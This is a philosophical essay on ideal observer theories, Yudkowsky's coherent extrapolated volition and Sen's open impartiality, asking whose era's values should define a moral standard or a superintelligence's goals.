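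Firth published a reply alongside Brandt's article and kept the analysis absolutist. Suppose Brandt was right about the psychology, and some ideal observers would condemn the rough play while others would be indifferent to it. Firth's analysis counts an act as wrong only if every ideal observer would condemn it, so the play is not wrong, and people who call it wrong are mistaken even though some fully ideal observers would share their reaction. If such splits are rare, the theory merely has gaps, but if every act has some possible dissenter, no act is right or wrong. A theorist could add characteristics to the ideal observer until the dissenters disappeared, but adding a characteristic only to produce agreement would settle the disputed question by definition.

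The other course is to relativize the observer. "Wrong for the Hopi" would then mean that any ideal observer who was otherwise normal for the Hopi would condemn the act. The philosopher Thomas Carson and others have developed versions of the theory that allow ideal observers to disagree. In a passage Ben-Moshe quotes, Carson describes an intermediate position, on which some moral questions have an objectively correct answer because all ideal observers would have the same attitude, while other questions have no such answer.

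There is a better reason to relativize than avoiding gaps. Taliaferro's encyclopedia entry presents it as peculiar for a person to disapprove of an act while believing that they would approve of it if they were impartial, better informed and aware of everyone's feelings. This gives people much more reason to defer to the observer they would themselves become than to one who started out as somebody else. But an observer who started out as a particular person belongs to that person's era. The Hopi of 1950 and the Hopi of 2950 may differ as much as two peoples of the same century, and each would have its own standard. Firth's theory would then no longer allow for disagreement between eras, as it was supposed to.

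### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick had already tried to describe an impartial standpoint that did not rest on anyone's sensibility. In *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick 1907), first published in 1874, he took it to be self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. He favoured counting the happiness of every being capable of pleasure and pain. He also held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, so posterity matters as much as the present generation except where its existence, or the effect of an act on it, is less certain. On this view, an act with an even chance of giving someone in the year 2900 a certain amount of happiness is worth half as much as an act sure to give a contemporary the same amount, entirely because of the lower probability.

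This is a very pure form of equal concern across times, but such concern does not determine what is good. Sidgwick argued separately that the good is happiness. Kawall (2012), in *Meaningful Lives, Ideal Observers, and Views from Nowhere*, complains that appeals to the viewpoint of the universe do not adequately account for the character of the being supposed to hold it. The universe has no reactions. A being at that standpoint might have some, but then it matters what sort of being it is, and the difficulty about normality returns. Sidgwick could avoid this difficulty only if reason can discover what is good without help from feeling, a view that is a form of moral realism.

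Bernard Williams attacked both the standpoint and the observer. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009, first published in 1982), Williams argued that Sidgwick's impartiality requires people to separate their dispositions from the theory that justifies them. A woman who loves her friend would have to regard that love, when she theorizes, as a useful way to increase total happiness. Williams doubted that anyone could live with both attitudes, since dispositions like hers make up much of a person's moral identity.

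In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams discusses utilitarians such as Peter Singer, who use an ideal observer to criticize people's special concern for their own species. In their view, people already feel compassion, but it fades with distance, whether of space, family, nation, race or species. An observer who takes on all suffering equally would correct this bias. Distance in time could be added to the list.

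Williams asked those who use the ideal observer model to take it literally. The observer would be aware of all the suffering that wild animals inflict on one another, so human beings would apparently have to consider policing nature, an idea he found crazy. He thought that taking on every creature's pain, even for a few seconds, would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and that people who really guided their actions by it would annihilate the planet if they could. Williams was describing a single moment, but an observer who judged the whole of history would take on the pain of every moment.

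Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that Williams had chosen an observer who notices only suffering, and that one who also noticed happiness would want to destroy the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams. He thinks any observer who resembled a human being would be so tormented that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would build a world of lasting happiness on the torture of one small child, and Alyosha says he would not.

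Singer and Savulescu have the better argument about the verdict itself. A surgeon who felt every incision would stop operating, and the patient might die as a result. The fact that an experience would break a mind does not show that the mind has judged correctly. But Grau's appeal to resemblance is a problem for Firth, because there is no normal reaction to perceiving everything at once. An observer with a normal mind would be unable to judge, and one whose mind could cope would differ from a human in the part of the mind that reacts. According to Kawall, Carson's 1984 version of the theory requires full information only about the case being judged. The observer would then have much less to take in when judging a quarrel between neighbours, but hardly less when judging a case that concerns the entire long-run future.

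Williams thought that people can extend their sympathies to other groups and to animals, and can reflect on their reactions and modify them, but only from inside human life. He imagined benevolent and reasonable aliens who run peaceful societies and propose to painlessly remove human prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Humans who resisted might organize under the banner "Defend humanity", and Williams thought this appeal to loyalty would be a perfectly intelligible ethical one.

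This is some progress, because it ties the standard to a species instead of a generation. But the boundary of the species becomes uncertain over a long enough period. Grau argues that "human being" in Williams's sense is an everyday concept, not a biologist's, so if half the population turned out to have silicon-based bodies, people would still count them as human. By the same reasoning, very distant descendants could count as human if people kept recognizing them as their own kind. We would then have to decide whether their recognition or ours settles the matter, which is again a question of which period's judgment counts.

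### Putting benevolence in

Campbell avoids the human norm by changing Firth's last characteristic. His observer is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal", meaning it has the simplest psychology that allows the other three traits. By "benevolent" he means that it cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. It is so simple that it has no feelings about privacy, honour or ceremony as such. Its reactions lead Campbell to an unusual form of utilitarianism, and he accepts even what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members were all very happy.

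An obvious objection is that the observer values welfare because Campbell decided it should. Worse, if benevolence belongs on the list because it is morally good, the theory assumes part of what it was meant to explain. Taliaferro's entry reports the same objection to including impartiality.

The charge of circularity can be answered. Caring about the welfare of conscious creatures is a psychological trait, and a theorist can describe it without using the word "good" in a moral sense. Firth left compassion out, but he agreed that including it would not be a logical mistake. Campbell rejects the kind of conceptual analysis that Firth was attempting. He proposes a revised concept of moral value and defends it by the aims that a moral theory ought to serve, so he can admit that he chose benevolence and give his reasons. Firth's observer has sympathies too, but they are included through the requirement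 that it be "normal", which makes them harder to notice and dispute.

The defence is weaker on whether the standard depends on when it was specified. Benevolence is not peculiar to 2018, since Campbell traces the theory back to Smith and to Smith's teacher Francis Hutcheson. But a theologian in 1270 could have used the same method to specify an observer who was properly informed, rational, pious and otherwise minimal. He would have had his own view of what a moral theory is for, and nothing in the structure of Campbell's theory shows he was wrong. Showing this would require an argument that benevolence has a better claim than piety in any century, which the definition of the observer cannot supply.

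### Knowing how the observer would react

Critics of these theories often object that ordinary people cannot know how an omniscient being would react. Kawall replies that they need only predict its reactions, as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. The predictions need not be certain, since most philosophers no longer require certainty for any kind of knowledge. Nobody has offered a reason to think that an ideal observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible. Kawall also distinguishes right acts from justified ones, so that people who do their best with the information they have are not to blame when hidden facts make the act wrong.

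Kawall thinks people should use whatever methods work, including conversation with others who can spot their biases. They can also learn from moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house in New York for the homeless during the Depression. Day was knowledgeable and virtuous, so her commitments are good evidence of what a virtuous ideal observer would approve of, even though there is no sign that she considered facts like the motion of distant comets.

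This is a fair reply for the everyday cases Kawall has in mind, where most of the relevant facts are within reach. It works less well for prejudices that a whole era shares, because people choose their exemplars by the standards they already have. An Athenian who wanted advice about abandoning a newborn could sensibly have gone to Plato or Aristotle, and both appear to have accepted the practice in some cases.

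## Extrapolated volition and its starting population

Firth's observer needed a normal human mind, and Firth could not say which minds are normal without choosing a population. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) started instead from the minds of actual people and used their own wishes to determine what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders could give it any goal but might be wrong about what is good. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want after learning and growing in certain ways, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

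### Fred and the two boxes

The simplest case involves a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and knows that one of two boxes contains it. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, much as Williams's thirsty man wants gin and not petrol.

A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him B, or quietly move the diamond into A. Just handing him A would not help him, and Yudkowsky explained why in several ways: Fred would be happier with B, he would later wish he had chosen it, he wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for B if he had known. These explanations lead to the same conclusion here, but they can lead to different ones in other cases. If the friend gave Fred an empty box and a drug that made him delighted with it, Fred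 would feel no disappointment or regret, but he still would not have got what he wanted.

In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence but has to say how someone should program it. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way would produce different Freds who wrote different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. But some of his present wishes are already relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

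Yudkowsky described how such extrapolations differ using three measures, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and no one could narrow it down. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and it also depends on how firm the steps towards the wish were. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

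Between friends, Yudkowsky recommended only short distances, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere for someone else's own good.

### From Fred to humanity

For humanity as a whole, the machine should act on the wish people would have if they were better informed, could think more quickly, had come closer to their own ideals of character, and had spent longer developing in one another's company. Yudkowsky had a short phrase for each of these conditions.

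The boxes illustrate *knew more*. *Thought faster* covers extra time and greater intelligence. For example, someone might want to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* deals with conflicts inside a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Learning more would end his belief in celestial beings. But if his wish to be free of hatred grew stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

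This clause fills much of the role that Campbell gave to benevolence, except that the ideal comes from the person rather than the theorist. The standard therefore depends less on the theorist's period and more on that of the people whose wishes the machine extrapolates. A man brought up among duellists may wish he were quicker to avenge an insult, and the clause would then strengthen his anger unless knowledge or argument changed that wish.

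The phrase *had grown up farther together* adds social interaction to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted to model how people would develop through interacting with each other, rather than alone in a padded cell, and he hoped the model would include the social forces that make people kinder. But social forces also cause value drift, so a simulated society's values could drift as a real one's do. He allowed the extrapolation to leave out influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash television. People's ideas about good and bad influences would then also affect the result.

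The machine acts on these wishes only where they cohere. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, so coherence is not the same as a simple majority. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires should count, and can even replace the whole procedure, so Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people want.

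Yudkowsky also had to decide how far to trust wishes that nobody today could understand. Suppose humanity's very distant selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons people today couldn't follow. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they already have. A mistaken prohibition usually does less harm than a mistaken command. If a thousand futures are open and the extrapolation wrongly rules one out, 999 are still available, whereas wrongly picking one eliminates all the others. He therefore wanted spread, muddle and distance to weaken commands much faster than prohibitions.

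This asymmetry affects how far CEV could depart from the opinions of its own era. Very distant selves are the most likely to have outgrown those opinions, and they could still stop a practice that seems harmless today. Yudkowsky hoped for such discoveries, and suggested that sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages might one day be seen as a crime against humanity. But if the same distant selves discovered a new good that present people could not understand, they would have much less power to bring it about. Later in the same paper, he demoted these rules because too much built-in compromise might make it hard for humanity to replace what the programmers first wrote. The rules could stay in the initial procedure only if they did not hinder that replacement.

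### A procedure that starts from the living

In the notation V = I(S), CEV takes S from the minds alive when the machine runs it, as Yudkowsky intended. He expected trillions of people or more might live in the future, but he wrote that the six billion alive in 2004 "carry the seed complexity" from which that future would grow. He thought at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to them. Later minds could rethink those decisions, but the people already alive would create those minds or become them.

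The proposal does not specify the year 2004, so a machine switched on in the year 3000 would start from the people alive then. The starting date could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a value A spreads because the communities that hold it grow faster. If reflection would lead everyone to accept A or everyone to reject it, CEV could give the same answer at both dates. If reflection would not change people's attitudes to A, a machine that started early would treat A as the wish of a small minority, and one that started late as the wish of nearly everyone.

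One correspondent suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or group and might be a better goal than the collective one. Yudkowsky asked how the machine could know which volition was most desirable except by looking at the person who used those words. People can't discover what the invented adjective "flongy" means by asking which definition they would choose if they were flongier, because they would need the definition first. They can, however, ask which definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting wiser selves the same question. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self" and cannot rely on a standard that has no basis in that self.

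This is a good argument that an extrapolation must start from somebody. It does not show that the starting point must be people alive now, because a peasant in 1300 also had a current self to extrapolate from. It also leaves open whether anyone can specify the direction of the extrapolation without relying on their own values.

Another correspondent, Christian Rovner, asked whether the machine would treat the volitions of current and historical people as data and extend the trends, which would have brought earlier eras into the calculation. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a detailed model of each individual mind. The machine would approximate the result of giving a person new knowledge, letting them sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years.

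Anyone who extended the trend in the example would conclude that humanity was heading toward A, whatever had caused A to spread. Someone who modeled individual minds would instead predict whether each person without A would adopt it after learning more. This would exclude the effects of future selection but not those of past selection, because the people being modeled are descendants of the groups that grew.

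### The generic human

Yudkowsky came nearest to a starting population not tied to any generation when he considered what to do if living humanity were a bad starting point. He supposed that perhaps only 20 per cent of people care about being kind, and that the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, since this would not harm the voters. He thought the programmers should not tamper with a running CEV to prevent this, but they could refuse to go ahead.

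The programmers might then extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse and unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three attempts. Choosing one option out of three gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He thought that searching through many options for one that suited them would be gerrymandering.

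A generic human is less tied to a particular century than a list of living people is, because hunger, fear and affection are older than any civilization. But a human mind also has to grow up somewhere. Yudkowsky warned that a machine that extrapolated only an infant's mind might produce a kind of super-infant, because the idea that infants should become adults comes from their parents and genes, not from the infant's mind. Programmers who gave the generic human no upbringing would face a similar problem. If they gave it an average upbringing, they would have to choose which period to average over, as Firth would have had to do with the word "normal". The programmers would also supply the push towards altruism and the standard of niceness, and they would judge both by the ideas of their own time.

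### What the ancient Greeks could have built

Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the proposal and tests it by imagining that the ancient Greeks invented superintelligence. At first, they would have told the machine to bring about glorious deaths in battle. But if they had noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and suspected that they might be wrong about some things themselves, they would have wanted to build something that did not fix their own ideals permanently.

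The Greeks could not simply tell the machine to do what is right, because it needs a question it can compute, and the word "right" does not supply one. Letting its values change at random would not help, since not every change is an improvement. The machine could predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that, but its own actions would influence those opinions. Even if it did nothing, people might spend the thousand years altering their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in permanent bliss. The Greeks would need to describe improvement abstractly enough to leave out battle and everything else they happened to prize. Arbital suggests changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

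Suppose one Greek admires death in battle because he believes the fallen live for ever in song and that no city can survive without such men. The machine works out how he would feel if he knew that most of the songs would be lost and that some cities would prosper in peace, and if he fully understood what it is like to die of a spear wound. He might well give up the ideal. The builders would not need to program that conclusion or even believe it. Arbital compares two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to a machine built with the other's figure, but both could accept one that reasons from the evidence.

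Unlike a list of commandments, a procedure can therefore discard its authors' opinions. Whether it would discard the Greeks' ideal of a glorious death depends on why they held it. If they valued such a death for its own sake and would still value it after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments, the machine would arrange glorious deaths as persistently as if they had written the ideal into it.

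The example is reassuring to modern readers only if the Greeks' extrapolation would come close to the modern one, and the story gives no evidence that it would. Smith's account of Athens counts slightly against it, since reflection did not turn Plato and Aristotle against abandoning infants, although their reflection fell far short of what Yudkowsky had in mind. The story also makes it easy to judge the Greeks' machine by whether later people would be satisfied with it. Carlsmith's test was whether the Greeks themselves would be satisfied on reflection, and a machine could pass that test and still horrify everyone born since.

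The result also depends heavily on who counts as part of the starting population. If the Greeks had extrapolated the volition of everyone then alive, they would have included slaves and women, who had little say in what Athens admired, and people in China and the Americas who had never heard of Achilles. Humanity in 400 BC might not have had a coherent wish for glory in battle. A broad starting population can correct for the ideals of a ruling class or a single people, but not for a value that almost everyone alive at the time shares.

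Arbital also describes a scenario in which the Greeks inspect the result before letting the machine act, and are horrified to see a future without glorious deaths. If they cancelled the plan, they would be vetoing the future on the basis of their unimproved opinions. But if they refused to look, so as not to interfere, they might miss a programming error that would turn their world into paperclips.

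### The case for using only the living

Arbital appeals first to fairness among people who could object. Builders who extrapolated only themselves and their friends would treat everyone else badly, and those people could oppose the project or stop supporting it. Dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot do either if the machine leaves them out.

"The people who are still alive" is also a simple boundary. Arbital calls it a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The boundary includes young children and uncontacted tribes, although they have no power over the project. This is partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and partly because those living people will live in the future that the machine shapes. The second reason applies at least as strongly to the unborn, so it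 does not favour including only the living over including later generations as well.

A commenter on the same Arbital page doubts that the boundary is an obvious choice. One person might want equal weight for everyone living, and another might include every creature whose wishes the machine could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might add all the humans who have ever lived, and a parent of many children might add future generations. The commenter also argues that equal votes are an odd way to prevent conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to cause it. In this view, the builders could keep the peace only by giving each person enough influence to make fighting pointless, which would favour the powerful.

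This objection shows that the boundary is not a neutral convention. A defender can still say that giving all living people equal weight is fairer than weighting them by power. But that is a moral judgment about whom the builders owe fairness to, and people in another era might judge differently.

The remaining reason is that the starting population need not be final. Yudkowsky wanted a starting point that people could revise. He rejected extrapolating each individual separately because separate individuals could not redesign the arrangement, whereas a collective could later choose to hand power to individuals. He suggested starting with living humans and letting the majority volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Arbital takes the same approach to the dead, so the machine can add Szilard later if a large enough majority of the living would, on reflection,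 think it fair to include him.

This makes the choice of starting population less risky, but the living still decide whether to include anyone else. Suppose there are ten living people and ninety dead ones and, for simplicity, that a majority decides. On reflection, six of the living would exclude the dead, while the other four and all of the dead would include them. A machine that started from the living would exclude the dead by six votes to four. If it started from everybody, the same procedure would include them by 94 votes to six, so the starting population determines who is included.

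The ability to widen the group later would also justify starting with a much smaller one. The builders could extrapolate only themselves and argue that their own extrapolated wishes will include everyone else if that is right. Arbital acknowledges that two of its reasons for leaving out other mammals would also support this, because including other people might also be a mistake and their extrapolated wishes might also be strange or horrible. Fairness to those who could object rules out the smaller group, so the case for including only living people rests mainly on fairness, and the ability to widen the group later adds little.

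Revision could also shrink the group whose volition is extrapolated. Yudkowsky conceded that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20 per cent. Arbital proposes letting the project's contributors, after extrapolation, veto a result they find too horrible. The machine would then try again, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated will that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. This might protect a minority from a cruel majority, but the contributors belong to the same era as the majority, so they would be poor judges of a mistake both groups shared.

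The first generation might also make some of its decisions permanent. Yudkowsky refused to write a Bill of Rights into the initial procedure because he did not think he was wise enough. But he guessed that humanity's extrapolated will would adopt one, and he thought it might bind every later system "even if we change our minds later".

### Fixing the word "right" to a speaker and a moment

The 2004 proposal concerned what a machine should do. Yudkowsky denied that its output would have any moral authority, and he felt no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* goes further and uses extrapolation to explain what "right" means. For each person at a single moment, the word refers to the fixed result that extrapolating that person's mind would return. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so people remain unsure what is right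 and can argue about it and be mistaken.

Suppose that a pill would make you think it right to murder children in secret. The word "fixed" rules out the absurd argument that you may as well take the pill because the murders will then be right. On Arbital's account they would still be wrong, because "right", as you use the word now, refers to the extrapolation of the mind you have now. The entry compares this with counting. If six apples are on a table, a pill that makes you believe there are seven does not add an apple. A stronger pill might make your brain do something other than counting, but there would still be six apples.

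The same reasoning covers whole populations. Suppose a drug in the world's water supply made everybody stop caring about privacy. Someone who cares about it now, and would go on caring after reflection, could truly say that privacy will still matter. Custom or selection could produce the same change over fifty generations, and that wouldn't change what the person means by "right" either.

CEV would respond differently to the drug, because a machine switched on afterwards would take its starting values from the altered minds. It might recover the old concern if people who learned about the drug would wish that nobody had taken it. If they would not, the machine would act on their indifference. Someone who spoke before the change could still truly call the result wrong, because the meaning of "right" depends on when the person is speaking, not on when the machine runs.

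Lewis faced a similar choice over who counts as "we" when he defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance with it. Who "we" are may depend on how widely people share these dispositions, and in the extreme case, someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself.

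Lewis therefore did not have to choose a generation in advance. If people in the year 7000 would want to want privacy once they vividly imagined it, then "we" can include them, and they and present speakers can discuss the same values. If value drift had removed that disposition, "we" could not include them. This seems an honest description, but it makes the shared standard smallest where values have drifted furthest, which is where people most want one.

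López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, develops Lewis's view by distinguishing "us" from "us as we actually are". *The Simpsons* is funny, roughly, if it is disposed to amuse us when we pay attention. Suppose everyone's sense of humour had been so different that the programme amused nobody. It would not have been funny if "funny" means what amuses people, whatever they happen to be like, but it would still have been funny if the word means what amuses us as we actually are. López de Sa thinks most people prefer the first description, and he favours a "flexible" account of values in general, though he admits that people often say they do not share the intuitions behind it. For murder, most would surely prefer the second description, which Arbital adopts.

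López de Sa proposes calling a property real if it is not flexible in this sense. The quantity that Arbital calls "right" would pass this test, and the entry claims to have rescued a form of moral realism. But a standard can pass and still have a source that belongs to a particular time. The quantity does not vary as people change, yet it is defined by what one particular mind would conclude, a definition that a stricter moral realist would not accept.

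The word "actually" is also not enough to stop drift. It rules out people as they might have been, but the people of the year 7000 will be actual people too. To keep their values from altering the standard, a definition must also name a time. Arbital does this by tying "right" to a person at a particular moment. This protects the speaker's standard from later drift but makes it depend on when the speaker lives, so someone who used "right" this way in 1300 would have fixed it to a mind of 1300.

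The starting date does not matter when values change only through good argument. If the extrapolation of a person in 1300 already included every argument that later persuaded people, it could return the same quantity as the extrapolation of a person today. If custom or selection caused the change, the two quantities may differ. Arbital accepts that a machine devoted to paperclips is not mistaken about what is right, because it is pursuing something else. The same would be true of two eras whose extrapolations differed, and people in neither era would have an argument that must persuade the other. The comparison with apples can obscure this, because an ancient Greek and a modern reader who count the apples on a table are doing the same calculation, but they may not be when they ask whether an act is right.

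## Counting people of every era in the starting population

If starting from the people of one era is arbitrary, the obvious fix is to start from the people of every era. A judge could consult people from other eras, listening to their reasons before deciding, or give them votes, so that their idealized values help settle the result. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew much the same distinction for people in other countries, and most of his argument also applies to people in other centuries.

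### Sen's case against closed groups

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, calls impartiality *closed* when only a society's members take part in judging it, and *open* when the judgment can also draw on people outside it. His main example of closed impartiality is the political philosopher John Rawls's "original position", an imagined situation in which a society's citizens agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides each citizen's own interests and place in society. His model of open impartiality is Smith's impartial spectator, who can come from anywhere.

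Sen brings three charges against closed impartiality. *Exclusionary neglect* means that people outside the group bear the consequences of its decisions without a voice in them. *Inclusionary incoherence* arises because a group's decisions can change who belongs to it. Suppose one set of institutions, A, would produce a population of 5 million, and another, B, would produce the same people and a million more. If all 6 million take part in the choice and pick A, a million of the participants never exist. If only the 5 million take part and pick B, a million people live under institutions they had no part in choosing. *Procedural parochialism* means the procedure removes each member's bias towards himself but leaves the biases all the members share. Sen thinks Plato and Aristotle accepted infanticide partly because they knew of no society that managed well without it.

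Neglect is a worse problem for future people than for foreigners. A foreigner can protest, bargain or emigrate, but someone who will be born in 2500 cannot. The charge of neglect hardly applies to the dead, since today's decisions no longer affect them, unless ignoring their wishes harms them. The charge of parochialism applies to excluding both past and future people, because either group may be free of a prejudice that everyone alive now shares. The charge of incoherence already concerned time. Sen makes it even against a version of Rawls's theory that covers the whole world, since the world's population also depends on its institutions.

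Some people want a closed procedure. Sen's extreme example is the Taliban's demand that only Islamic clerics committed to the Shariah should try Osama bin Laden. They accepted in principle that the judges should be impartial, but only within one religious code. A generation could likewise insist on being judged only by its own code, but then it would have no grounds to object when its descendants did the same.

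### Whether Rawls is closed and Smith open

Sen's critics dispute both halves of this contrast. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, defends Rawls by treating the original position as one part of a larger theory. That theory also includes public reason, in which citizens justify political decisions to one another on grounds that others can accept, and reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Elmore argues that these leave plenty of room for outside views, so local prejudice need not distort the original position. Sen had already granted that reflective equilibrium has no territorial limit. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to assess the original position by itself or the theory as a whole, and the second seems fairer to Rawls. But reflective equilibrium starts from the judgments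 of whoever carries it out. Someone in 1300 could test his judgments against every book in the world and still reach different conclusions from someone who did so today.

Riley (2011) defends Rawls more bluntly in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, arguing that an outsider's view may help in a particular case, but that whether it does is a matter of chance, and that impartiality is the whole point of Rawls's model. This does not fully answer Sen's charge, because the veil of ignorance hides what distinguishes the participants from one another but not what they have in common. If everyone in a society believes that women reason less well than men, a participant who does not know his or her own sex still believes it, and might accept a principle that keeps women out of public office.

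The other half of the contrast depends on Sen's reading of Smith, which Bréban and Gilardone (2020) call somewhat unfaithful in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*. Smith's impartial spectator is a figure in a person's own imagination, whom Smith also called the "man within". Sen's spectators are real people who bring their own experiences and prejudices to a public discussion. They resemble Smith's "man without", the actual onlooker. Fonna Forman-Barzilai, one of the critics Bréban and Gilardone survey, goes further and classes Smith's own theory as closed. Bréban and Gilardone are more forgiving, since Sen said he was extending Smith's idea for his own purposes.

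Smith did give real onlookers an important role. He observed that in wartime each citizen lives among people who share his hostility to the enemy, which reinforces it. The only impartial spectators are neutral nations, and they are too far away for anyone to notice them. Bréban and Gilardone suggest that contact with neutral nations might make the warring ones more impartial.

When a whole era shares a prejudice, people from other centuries can play the part of neutral nations, though they are poor onlookers in some respects. Smith's "man without", the actual spectator, often lacks facts that the "man within", or conscience, has. A theologian of 1270 would need years of explanation before he could judge a modern bank. Real onlookers also influence people partly by being present, so Aristotle's disapproval is easier to bear than a neighbour's.

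### Consulting other eras

Sen separates two grounds for listening to someone. *Membership entitlement* is a person's right to be heard as one of the group, while *enlightenment relevance* means that a person deserves a hearing because her view might improve the group's understanding. When investigators of a collapsed bridge call a foreign engineer, they do so for her knowledge and don't need to decide what fraction of a vote she should have.

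Consulting other eras in this way needs no weights. An argument against slavery is as good when one person in 1300 makes it as when a billion people do. The method also avoids inclusionary incoherence. As Sen points out, a spectator does not have to belong to the group, so the group's decisions can change its membership without affecting the spectator's standing. Sen admits that the spectator would still find it very hard to say how large a population should be.

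The people consulted also do not have to agree about everything. Sen accepts a ranking that leaves many pairs of options unranked, because people who disagree about inheritance law can still work together to end famine. Such partial rankings allow useful agreement between eras, but adding more eras can shrink that agreement and never expand it. Suppose that people today, after scrutiny, rank four futures K, L, M, N from best to worst, giving six ranked pairs. If another era ranks them K, M, L, N, the two agree about five of the pairs. If a third era ranks them N, K, L, M, all three agree only that K is better than L and better than M. A standard built from what every era accepts might rule out famine and massacre but give no guidance on privacy and ceremony.

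Consulting other eras also leaves the judgment to someone from a particular era. Sen says that an unfamiliar viewpoint raises a question that may deserve dismissal after adequate consideration, but whoever considers it judges another era's reasons by the habits of their own. A modern economist who reads Aquinas on usury might keep his distinction between lending money and sharing a risk, and drop his appeal to the proper use of money. Aquinas, reading the economist, might keep the account of capital markets and drop the assumption that a willing borrower cannot be wronged.

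Some of what other eras have to offer may be lost before the sorting begins. In *Are Reasons Enough*, Mei objects that Sen expects public debate to turn inherited convictions into reasons that outsiders can share. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Mei argues that convictions often come before reasons and belong to an ethical order that does not translate easily into another. Mei's example is land, which economists treat as a factor of production. Suppose a villager in 1300 says nobody may sell a certain field, because its rent pays for prayers for the donor's soul. A modern judge might record this as the donor's preference, or as the field's sentimental value to the village. The villager would accept neither description, because he thinks the sale would harm someone now in purgatory.

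Mei recommends learning the other tradition from the inside before looking for agreement. A historian can do this for the villagers of 1300, although none of them is left to correct the historian's mistakes. Nobody can do it for the year 7000, because any argument people now attribute to that year is one somebody has already thought of.

### Giving other eras votes

Voting would take part of the decision away from the present judge. It also requires a list of voters, and who is on it can reverse the result.

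The smallest starting population is the living, about 8 billion people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) uses them mainly because they are the people who could object to being left out. Including everyone who has ever lived would raise the number to about 117 billion, according to a 2022 estimate by the Population Reference Bureau. The living make up about 7 per cent of that total, and nearly half were born before the year 1. Most of the estimate is informed guesswork, because few societies before modern times counted births.

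Future people could outnumber both the living and the dead. If births continued at roughly the present 130 million a year for five thousand years, 650 billion more people would be born. If 10 per cent of the living, 60 per cent of the dead and 5 per cent of these future people would, on reflection, put the honour of their ancestors above their own comfort, a vote among the living would reject that priority by nine to one. Adding the dead would produce a 57 per cent majority in favour, and adding future people as well would reduce support to 13 per cent, even though nobody's idealized values had changed.

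Including the dead is also difficult in practice, because Yudkowsky's procedure needs a detailed model of each mind, and most of the dead left nothing from which anyone could build one. A machine would have to fill the gaps with general knowledge about human beings, most of it drawn from recent people. A large share of the dead also died as small children, and someone would have to choose an upbringing for them, as they would for Yudkowsky's generic human.

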